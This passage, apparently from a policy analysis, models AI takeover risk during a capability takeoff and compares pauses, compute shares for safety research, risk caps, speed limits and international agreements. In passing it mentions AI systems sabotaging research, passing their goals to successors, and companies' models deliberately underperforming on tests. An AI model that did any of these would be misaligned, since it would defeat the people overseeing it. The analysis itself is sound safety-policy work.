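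At the end of the takeoff period, for example, state risk and full-speed transition risk would each be 2.82 a month without any safety knowledge. A developer that has advanced at full speed has built up safety knowledge of S = 1.55 by then, which multiplies both figures by 0.21. Each kind of risk therefore contributes 0.60 a month, and the total hazard rate is 1.20 a month.

The developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research speeds up with more computing power and with stronger models, which by the end make it ten times as fast for the same computing power. In the main scenario, stronger models do not speed up safety research. Half of its progress needs no dedicated computing power, since developers also learn from studying the models they already run. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power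 it receives. Raising that share from 5 to 100 percent therefore multiplies the speed of safety research by only 0.5 + 0.5√20, or about 2.7.

### Judgments and assumptions

The risk figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal for slowing AI development through US regulation. In its example, hypothetical assessors expect a full-speed takeoff to last 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If regulators capped each company's risk, that chance would fall to about 40 percent. The proposal presents these numbers only as an illustration and describes both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment as highly uncertain. Gan added the assumptions needed to turn the figures into a model.

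| Input | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | Judgment |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Judgment |
| Chance of catastrophe under regulation | 40% | Judgment |
| Time a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped | About 12 months | Judgment |
| What lowers the risk to 40% | A 12-month pause at the start | Gan's assumption |
| State and transition risk at full speed | Equal at every date | Gan's assumption |
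| Danger in the upper half of the capability scale | Three quarters of the total | Gan's assumption |
| Computing power at full speed | 50% capability research, 5% safety research, 45% customers | Gan's assumption |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |

The two risk figures imply how productive safety research must be. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent chance to 0.511. The 12-month pause itself adds 0.018, so research during the pause has to cut the hazard that follows it from 1.386 to 0.493, a reduction of 8.3 percent per month, compounded monthly.

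The rest of the scenario depends on this 8.3 percent, which has little support. The AI Futures Project expected regulation to work partly by making companies choose safer designs, monitor their models and withdraw any that misbehaved. Gan attributes the whole improvement to research during a pause, which could overstate what research achieves.

As a rough check, Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates takeover risk at 75 percent with almost no dedicated safety effort, falling to 7 percent with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. At Gan's rate, ten years of research before takeoff would lower the risk to about 3 percent, so Greenblatt seems somewhat less optimistic about how much time reduces risk. His figures are judgments too, and his best case also includes a slower takeoff.

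### A slope that ends like a cliff

At full speed, the monthly hazard rate starts at 0.0047 and reaches 1.20 by the time takeoff is complete. The table tracks this rise using Gan's formulas. The last column shows how long a 10 percent risk budget would last if the hazard stayed at that month's rate.

| Month | Capability | Hazard rate per month | Chance of catastrophe so far | Life of a 10% risk budget |
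|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0047 | 0% | 22 months |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 4% | 10 months |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.035 | 15% | 3 months |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 29% | 1 month |
| 17 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 52% | 9 days |
| 18 | 1 | 1.20 | 75% | Under 3 days |

A developer that started with a 10 percent budget and advanced at full speed would use it up in about ten months. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard would come in the last three months.

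Near its end, this accumulating-risk model behaves almost like a cliff-edge model. The hazard rate more than triples between months 17 and 18, and canceling that one month's rise would take 14 extra months of safety research at its usual pace. Someone who noticed the danger in month 17 would have no time to respond with research. But the chance of catastrophe has already reached 29 percent by month 15, when it would still be zero in a true cliff-edge model.

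The hazard rate rises about 250-fold from start to end, mostly because the frontier speeds up. By the end, the frontier is moving 28 times as fast as at the start, and each unit of capability is nine times as dangerous. Even if every unit of capability were equally dangerous, half the danger would fall in the last three months, because the frontier crosses the upper half of the scale in that time.

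Stopping late wouldn't help much. A developer that stopped just short of the final level would remove the transition risk, but the state risk of 0.60 a month would use up a 10 percent budget in about five days. This result depends heavily on Gan's even split, which makes the two risks equal at every date. The split implies that a model becomes more dangerous to run partly because its successor is arriving faster, and there is no obvious reason why it should. If state risk rose more slowly, a late stop would be safer than it looks here.

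### The head start that safety needs

Suppose the developer does only safety research at first, then advances along the normal path with safety research back at its usual pace. The length of this head start measures how far safety lags behind what a given level of risk requires. Gan's formula for a pause gives the following figures.

| Accepted chance of catastrophe | Head start at the usual pace of safety research | Head start with all computing power in safety research |
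|---|---|---|
| 75% | None | None |
| 50% | 8 months | 3 months |
| 40% | 12 months | 4 months |
| 25% | 19 months | 7 months |
| 10% | 33 months | 11 months |
| 5% | 47 months | 15 months |

At full speed, safety is 33 months of ordinary research short of the 10 percent standard. The developer can't wait that long if a rival would catch up within a year, but putting everything into safety would shorten the wait to 11 months, which it can just manage. Reaching 5 percent this way would take longer than the rival needs to catch up.

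These waits depend heavily on how productive safety research is. If each month of research achieved half as much, the 11-month wait would become 29 months. The existing systems would be as dangerous as before, but the developer would enter takeoff knowing less and learn less during it.

### The minimum time for learning

A limit on the hazard rate leads to a similar calculation. Gan considers a limit of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The AI Futures Project's example is 1 percent per company. At full speed, the hazard rate passes Gan's limit in month 13. A constant hazard rate at that limit would use up a 10 percent risk budget in about two months.

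The final model's state risk without any safety knowledge is 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so it must be halved about 5.8 times. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the developer needs at least 17.2 months of learning before it can run the final model within the ceiling. With safety research at its usual 5 percent share, the same learning takes 47 months. A full-speed developer reaches the final level in month 18, which is 29 months before it could run the model within the ceiling.

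The developer has 30 months in total if it is allowed to finish a year late. The 17.2 months fit within this only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan's estimate. Below that, no schedule meets both the ceiling and the deadline. Pausing at a different time or changing the order of the work doesn't help, because neither makes the developer learn faster.

A developer has to do more than meet the 57 percent requirement, because one that spends all its computing power on safety never advances. It also has to account for the transition risk of the last step. At full speed, that risk doubles the hazard, so the developer has to halve the hazard once more.

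### Learning first, then developing normally

Gan's solution relies on the growth in computing power. For the first year, the developer holds capability constant and does only safety research while its computing power quadruples. It can then follow the full-speed path one year late, using an eighth of its computing power for capability research instead of half, and the other seven eighths for safety research.

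This plan keeps the hazard under the ceiling if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as estimated. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results don't show whether another plan would work. If the estimate is right, the plan leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. At 69 percent of the estimated productivity, the plan's risk is 8 percent and the full-speed risk is slightly above 75 percent.

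The ceiling alone would allow a hazard of 0.0492 for all 30 months, which would mean a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The plan's risk is far lower because its hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end.

In exchange for this safety, customers get no service until month 30. They lose all the value they would have received in the first two years, and 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The five-year loss is proportionally smaller because growing computing power and better models make the later years much more valuable. In the full-speed scenario, the first two years account for only about 7 percent of the five-year total.

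A regulator who was confident in Gan's productivity estimate could choose a plan under which customers lose less. The developer would do only safety research for seven and a half months, then give 21 percent of its computing power to capability research, 40 percent to safety research and 39 percent to customers. Customers would lose about half the value of the first two years, but only 4 percent of the value over five years. The chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent. The plan would have no room for error, because the hazard reaches the ceiling at the last step even if the estimate is right. Better evidence about safety research would therefore benefit customers as well as regulators.

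### More safety research without a delay

Developers could also reduce the lag while keeping capability on its full-speed schedule, by moving computing power from customers to safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates what this would achieve if customers gave up 11.5 percent of the value of their services during takeoff, or about two months' worth.

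Raising safety research's share of computing power from 5 to 15 percent throughout would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Spending the same budget mostly at the beginning would lower it to 51 percent. In that plan, safety research starts with more than a third of computing power and returns to 5 percent by the middle of the capability scale. Early research protects against more of the danger, and customers give up less because the models they go without are weaker. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent, the same early spending would lower it to 14 percent.

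Even if customers gave up 69 percent of the value of their services during takeoff, the chance of catastrophe would still be 30 percent. The chance is much lower under the learn-first plan because that plan adds a year and uses nearly all the computing power for safety.

Developers could instead take the computing power from capability research, which also gives safety researchers more time. But better models would then arrive later, and customers would wait longer for the computing power that becomes available when capability research is finished. Which source involves the smaller loss depends on how much of that freed computing power customers could use and on how much capability research uses now. In Gan's calculations for a budget of this size, taking it from capability research loses less once that research uses more than 64 percent of computing power, however much customers could use.

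Anthropic's accounts suggest that it may be past that point. Gan calculates from them that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the share for research alone could be lower. Anthropic also estimated that safety received about 6 percent of its research computing in one week of 2026, close to the 5 percent of all computing in the scenario.

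### Whether to pause early or late

A month's pause does more good than harm if the research removes more future hazard than the wait adds. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead, m the rate at which a month of research reduces it, and w the hazard rate while the developer stands still. The month saves about

mA − w

This is the trade-off behind Binder's and Bostrom's conditions, but with the risk spread over the whole takeoff period instead of falling on one launch date. At the start, m is 0.086 for ordinary safety research, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause lowers cumulative hazard by 0.117. As capability rises, A shrinks because the developer has already taken much of the risk, and w grows because the current model is more dangerous. From month 15.9, a pause with ordinary safety research raises cumulative hazard.

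The next table applies this to a 12-month pause in which the developer moves the computing it uses for capability research to safety, then follows the rest of the full-speed path.

| Month when the pause starts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| 0 | 15% |
| 12 | 31% |
| 15 | 50% |
| 17 | 81% |

The AI Futures Project takes the opposite view, arguing that slowing down matters most late in takeoff, when going too fast is more dangerous and smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* makes a related case for accepting some risk of losing control early on to have more time later to make sure people can safely hand over to AI.

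The main reason for this view is that stronger models will help safety research, and Gan's main scenario leaves out that help. Gan therefore tests two changes. In one, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff. In the other, half of what researchers learn at the start no longer works on the final models.

| Safety research at the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
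|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| As productive as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting reduces the risk noticeably only when both changes apply, and even then the best time to pause is when capability has reached just 0.18. Gan doesn't test a larger speed-up, but the same formula applies. If safety research became ten times as productive, as capability research does, and all the knowledge carried over, the best time to start the pause would be around month 6, and the risk would fall from about 15 to 13.5 percent.

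In this model, the danger of running an advanced system during a late pause outweighs the benefit of smarter helpers. The AI Futures Project could reply that the late state risk is an assumption, and that a developer that caught its model misbehaving could withdraw the model while working on the problem. Companies would have a strong reason to do so under the project's preferred form of regulation. The project also accepts one argument for spending time at lower capability levels, which is that rivals have less worth stealing if security is poor.

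A ceiling on the hazard rate further restricts when a pause can start. It rules out pauses that begin after the ceiling has been breached, and it can also rule out early ones. If safety research triples in productivity but loses half its early results, and the ceiling is the looser 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it started earlier, the developer wouldn't learn enough that still worked on the final models. Under the stricter ceiling of 0.0492 a month, no 12-month pause works at any date.

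An early pause can help even if safety research makes no progress. The developer's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so afterwards the developer crosses the dangerous levels faster and spends less time exposed to state risk. In this case, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, but one that starts after month 12.8 raises it. If hurried steps are more dangerous than slow ones, the sudden catch-up could make even an early pause harmful.

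### A slower takeoff

A takeoff period of 36 months helps less than its length suggests, because Gan refits the model to give the same 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The minimum learning time under the matching ceiling rises from 17.2 of 30 available months to 24 of 48. This modestly increases the room for error. Safety research would have to be at least 50 percent as productive as estimated for any plan to work, down from 57 percent, and at least 59 percent for the learn-first plan, down from 69 percent. Under the learn-first plan, customers would lose 43 percent of five years of service because they would have to wait until month 48.

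### A lower starting risk

Many forecasters would put the full-speed risk below 75 percent. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25 percent chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. These figures don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so estimates that do should be higher.

Gan finds that a lower starting risk doesn't change how productive safety research has to be, but this result depends on lowering the ceiling in proportion. If the full-speed risk is 5 percent, the matching ceiling is 0.0018 a month instead of 0.0492. If the safety standard stays the same, a lower starting risk makes a large difference. The table keeps the original ceiling and Gan's estimate of 8.3 percent progress a month.

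| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Full-speed progress until a 10% budget runs out | Minimum learning time for the 0.0492 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10 months | 17.2 months |
| 25% | 16 months | 10.5 months |
| 10% | 18 months | 6.2 months |
| 5% | Never runs out | 3.2 months |

Someone who estimates the starting risk at 5 percent and accepts 10 percent doesn't need a pause. Much of the disagreement about how much delay AI safety requires could therefore come from different estimates of the starting risk, even among people who agree on how quickly research lowers it.

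### Danger that continues after takeoff

The scenario includes no danger after month 18, or after month 30 in the learn-first plan. This makes sense if AI that beats top experts and is still under human control can help align its successors. If the final model instead stays as dangerous to run as before, and only further safety research at the usual 5 percent share makes it safer, the full-speed developer faces another 6.9 of cumulative hazard, which raises the chance of catastrophe to 99.98 percent. Moving computing power from customers to safety research at a constant rate, within the 11.5 percent budget, lowers that chance only to about 99 percent.

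The learn-first plan holds up better, but only if safety research is productive. If research is as productive as Gan estimates, the plan's total risk would rise from 2 to about 5 percent. If it is 69 percent as productive, the total risk would rise from 8 to about 39 percent. The developer would finish with a state risk of about 0.025 a month, which falls slowly when research is weak. It would have to keep using a large share of its computing power for safety research after takeoff, or withdraw the model until the developer had learned more.

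### Knowledge that doesn't transfer

The case for learning first also depends on today's safety research remaining effective on much stronger models. If half of the early knowledge is lost by the end of takeoff, the learn-first plan would fail in the scenario it was designed for. It would stay under the ceiling only if safety research were at least 7 percent more productive than Gan's estimate.

Safety work seems likely to lose some of its benefit when carried over to a new model. For example, the best method from Anthropic's experiment with automated safety research brought no significant improvement in a full-scale commercial model. That is only one method, and other results, such as better security or tools for checking a model's reasoning, may carry over well. To estimate the loss, researchers could develop a safety technique on one generation of models and measure how much of its benefit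 remains on the next without further work.

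## How safety rules reflect the models

A safety rule can work well against one kind of danger and badly against another. Stopping at a fixed capability level makes sense if the risk of catastrophe jumps just beyond that level, while a cap on monthly risk makes sense if danger builds up over time. Companies and regulators have to choose their rules without knowing which model is right.

### Capability thresholds

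Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have built safety frameworks around capability thresholds. Once a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer is supposed to have matching safeguards in place before going further.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as updated in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model with "high" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "critical" capability needs them during development too. OpenAI said it would halt development at the critical level until it had worked out what safeguards were needed. It also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

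Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, uses early-warning tests to leave a buffer below each threshold. If a model reached the warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or run more precise tests. This buffer corresponds to the safety margin in the cliff-edge model. It has to cover how far capability can rise between tests, so if AI doubles the speed of progress, the company needs to double the buffer or test twice as often.

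Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic then dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the industry. In the cliff-edge model, dropping the commitment is a major change, because a threshold protects people only if developers stop there.

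Thresholds work less well if danger builds up below them. Suppose three developers each stay just under their thresholds for two years, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe every month. The combined chance of catastrophe over the two years is about 30 percent, although nobody has broken a rule. A threshold can also be in the wrong place. If the capability level that triggers catastrophe is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 and a company sets its threshold at 5, there is an even chance that the company will pass the dangerous level before it reaches its threshold.

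### Pausing, or reserving computing power

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four kinds of US regulation, shortly after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to work on ways to slow AI development. The project is confident that strong limits would be worthwhile by the time AI fully automates coding, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030.

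The simplest proposal is a temporary pause, in which companies use their computing power only to serve customers or leave it idle. The government could start one quickly. Companies could still generate training data beforehand and find cheaper ways to run their models, so they would make some progress as soon as the pause ended.

During such a pause, state risk continues because existing models stay in service. Safety research also loses its computing power. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause with all computing power going to customers lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 63 percent. If the computing power used for capability research goes to safety research instead, the chance falls to 20 percent, even if capability research resumes afterwards with its usual share.

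The project also proposes minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. In its example, companies give at least 70 percent to customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, with some exceptions. A company that used this share for capability research would be funding research that helps its competitors. But a company might keep its production code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less relevant. The project would start with a safety share of about 5 percent while working out the details.

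In the cliff-edge model, requiring a minimum share of computing power for safety research slows the capability frontier and speeds up the safety range. The project assumes that safety research would still advance capability as much as another 5 percent of computing power would, bringing capability's effective share to 10 percent. At that share, Gan's formulas give a takeoff of about 28 months instead of 18, during which safety knowledge grows about 1.6 times as fast as usual.

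The rule helps only if the extra time produces useful safety research. If the research achieves nothing, a version that delays takeoff by a year raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 80 percent, because developers spend longer with each dangerous model. The project itself criticizes fixed shares for adding most of the extra time at low capability levels, when it would prefer to slow down later.

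### A lag on the models used for research

Under another proposal, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would weaken the feedback loop in which each model helps to build the next. It would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor. The public would get access to new models before companies used them to speed up research.

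The rule has its largest effect when progress is fast. In Gan's full-speed scenario, a nine-month-old model would do research at 83 percent of the newest model's speed at the start of takeoff, but at only 15 percent by the end. Under the rule, the newest models would improve more slowly, so the gap would be smaller, but most of the delay would still come late in the takeoff. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule because they would expect it to cause little delay.

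A late delay helps if the last steps are dangerous because developers take them too quickly, but it prolongs the worst period if the main danger is running the current model. Gan tests a lag of 21 months, long enough to make some capability levels arrive a year late. If safety research achieves nothing, this lag raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 92 percent.

### A monthly cap on risk

The AI Futures Project considers it best in principle to limit risk directly. Independent assessors with access to each company's systems would estimate the risk the company will create over a coming period, and the government would require a weighted average of their estimates to stay below a cap. The project gives the example of a cap of 1 percent existential risk per company per month.

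The figure starts from the project's estimate of a 40 percent chance of takeover under good regulation. Three companies would share the corresponding cumulative hazard of 0.511. The proposal doesn't state how many months it divides this by, in the text or the footnotes. The 18 months of a full-speed takeoff give

0.511 / (3 × 18) = 0.0095

or just under 1 percent a month. But regulation is supposed to make takeoff longer. If takeoff lasted 30 months, using the year that the project thinks the United States could spare, the figure would be 0.57 percent. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk for all 30 months would create a 59 percent chance of catastrophe.

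The project's 1 percent figure is an average, and the project would set the maximum higher because the early months are probably safer. It acknowledges that even 1 percent is an enormous risk. US aviation rules allow a 1 in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and a 1 percent risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour.

A cap gives companies a reason to choose safer designs even if those are ten times less efficient, and it lets them advance quickly when they can show that doing so is safe. All of this depends on the risk estimates, about which the project has several doubts:

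- Existing outside assessments, such as METR's, don't give a probability of catastrophe.
- Assessors would have to agree on what counts as a takeover. Waiting until a billion people are dead would be far too late for governments to act, but an earlier sign, such as a chief executive being unable to switch off a data center, is harder to define and agree on.
- Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use such subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked.
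- Estimates for the near future may give companies little reason to do long-term safety research or to count the harm if a rival steals their model.

A monthly cap on risk can also fail when the estimates are right. Suppose the next advance has a 10 percent chance of crossing a fixed but unknown threshold. A company could spread the advance over ten months and stay at about 1 percent a month, but the total risk would still be about 10 percent unless safety research raised the threshold in the meantime. A cap could also miss lasting damage to society that no single company's monthly assessment covers.

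### Speed limits

A speed limit restricts how far capability can rise in a given time. The economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo make a formal case for one in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a technology is either good or harmful, and nobody is sure which. People learn about it by expanding it, which they can't undo, and by waiting, which delays any benefits. A company knows at least as much as the regulator but cares less about the harm or gains more from success.

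The regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, then makes that path an upper limit, revising it as evidence arrives. A company may go more slowly, but only if it has learned something worrying or sees value in waiting. Because the company tolerates more risk than the public, its extra caution also benefits the public. The result is at least as good as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly. No rule can guarantee more, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. If the technology has finitely many possible levels, this limit is also the only rule that provides this guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

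The guarantee covers a single company that obeys the limit. It doesn't cover a foreign rival, and it depends on the quality of the regulator's information. A speed limit also needs a unit for measuring capability. The AI Futures Project suggests combining the results of many tests into one score. It warns that companies might deliberately make their models underperform, but thinks auditors could probably detect this.

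Toby Ord suggests that a moratorium could limit yearly capability gains, set a capability ceiling, or limit how much computing power AI can use for AI research. He prefers a moratorium to a pause because people would have to make a case for lifting it, whereas a pause implies that development will resume. He argues that if five years of progress happened in one, people might miss the smaller failures that would otherwise prompt them to improve safety, which fits the gradual-edge view. But a fixed ceiling could leave many developers just below it, ready to race if it were lifted.

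A speed limit, like any slowdown, does harm if all the risk is state risk. It reduces transition risk only if danger rises more than proportionally with speed or if people learn enough during the delay.

### Fixing the dates or fixing the risk

Gan compares rules that fix each use's share of computing power with rules that cap the monthly hazard. Fixed shares determine when AI reaches each capability level, but the risk then depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. Under a cap, the dates depend on how long researchers take to make the next advance safe enough.

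The table compares the case where safety research is as productive as Gan estimates with the case where it is a quarter as productive. Every rule delays development by about a year in the first case. Gan adjusts the underlying danger so that the chance of catastrophe without any rule is 75 percent in both cases.

| Rule | Chance of catastrophe, research as estimated | Chance of catastrophe, research a quarter as productive | Longest delay, research a quarter as productive |
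|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares (25% safety, 7.7% capability) | 16% | 60% | 12 months |
| 12-month pause with extra safety research | 20% | 55% | 12 months |
| 21-month lag on research models | 68% | 87% | 12 months |
| Cap on the industry's monthly hazard | 65% | 95% | 52 months |

The cap performs badly because Gan's developers advance at full speed until they reach it in month 13, then slow down just enough to stay at it. Even if research is as productive as estimated, they spend about 17 months at the maximum hazard of 0.0492 a month, which adds 0.83 to the cumulative hazard. With weak research, they spend far longer at that maximum. The learn-first plan described earlier obeys the same cap and leaves only a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, so a regulator using a cap should also limit the total risk over the whole period.

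The comparison also depends on how dangerous AI is when safety research is weak. If Gan leaves the underlying danger unchanged, halving research productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent. The cap then lowers the risk to 88 percent instead of raising it, but the delay is almost 33 months.

Caps do much better if stronger models help safety research, as the AI Futures Project expects them to. When safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, a cap that delays development by a year lowers the chance of catastrophe to 10 percent, compared with 12 percent under minimum shares. In all ten versions of the model, minimum shares lower the risk, by 15 to 71 percentage points, while the cap's effect ranges from a 24-point increase to a 74-point decrease. Minimum shares are therefore the safer choice for a regulator who is unsure how productive safety research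 will be, although even they can raise the risk slightly if that research achieves almost nothing.

### Competing companies

Anthropic's argument against pausing alone depends on how its rivals would respond. In Gan's model of a race between three companies, arriving first improves a company's chance of winning the market, but the company counts only its own third of the shared danger. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, while companies acting together would accept it for a cut of 0.0025.

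In the model, the common rule that is best for the three companies together would lengthen takeoff from 18 to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. If only one company adopted the same restraint, its rivals would slow down somewhat and the chance would fall to 57 percent. This supports Anthropic's view that a common rule achieves much more than restraint by one company, though a reduction of 18 percentage points is still large.

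Voluntary audits have a limited effect in this model. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to monitor their models and have outsiders audit them. It doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan finds that if every company raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, they would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. These figures depend on Gan's assumption about how strongly the companies want to win, which he sets to match an assumed racing speed.

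*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed and makes disaster more likely once one of them reaches AGI. It also finds that mergers, limits on resources or binding commitments can help in some circumstances.

### Competing countries

A rule that binds every domestic company can still fail if a foreign rival keeps going. Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that the 69-month rule would let a rival country overtake after about 14 months.

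A leader that stops completely has longer than its lead suggests, because the rival can no longer copy new advances. Let G be the capability gap, a the rival's monthly progress from its own research, and δ the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying. The gap shrinks by a + δG a month, so the rival catches up after

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

months. Suppose the rival advances by 4.9 units a month, 1 from its own research and 3.9 from copying, and is 29.4 units behind. At its present pace it would catch up in six months. But copying slows as the gap closes, so it actually takes twelve. Better security would lengthen this time, and in Gan's full model, halving the rate of copying adds almost three months. The AI Futures Project also argues that slowing US companies would slow China, since Chinese developers would have less advanced models to copy.

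The rival's presence also changes how the rules compare. If both countries race, Gan puts the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world at 80 percent. A 12-month pause by the leader, with extra safety research, lowers this to 29 percent, and minimum shares with 5 percent for capability research lower it to 41 percent. The monthly cap raises it to 97 percent and the lag on research models raises it to 87 percent, because both slow the leader late in takeoff, letting the rival draw close at dangerous capability levels.

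These results assume that the danger ends everywhere when the first country completes takeoff. If the rival also completes its takeoff, the chance of catastrophe is 94 percent even with the leader's pause, and 86 percent with the minimum shares.

Pausing together would keep either country from falling behind, but only if each could detect cheating in time. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the faster it can catch up. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a secret program would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

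Gan uses invented values to estimate how long such an agreement could last. Each country values the pause at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and successful cheating at 3.2. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, both return to the race. Cheating offers no advantage if the chance of timely discovery is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent. As the time available to discover cheating shrinks, maintaining that chance requires more monitoring. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement.

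Halving the cost of monitoring lets the agreement last nearly 32 months, while a two-month response time shortens it to 11. If the agreement also requires the rival to match the leader's safety research, it can last about 25 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both sides. Closely matched rivals have less time. A country that is six months behind but has the leader's computing power could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement would hold at the original monitoring cost.

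Limiting the growth of computing power would address the cause of the problem. Ord suggests that countries could destroy matching numbers of chips. He compares this to sawing bombers in half on the runway during the Cold War, where the other side's spy planes could see them.
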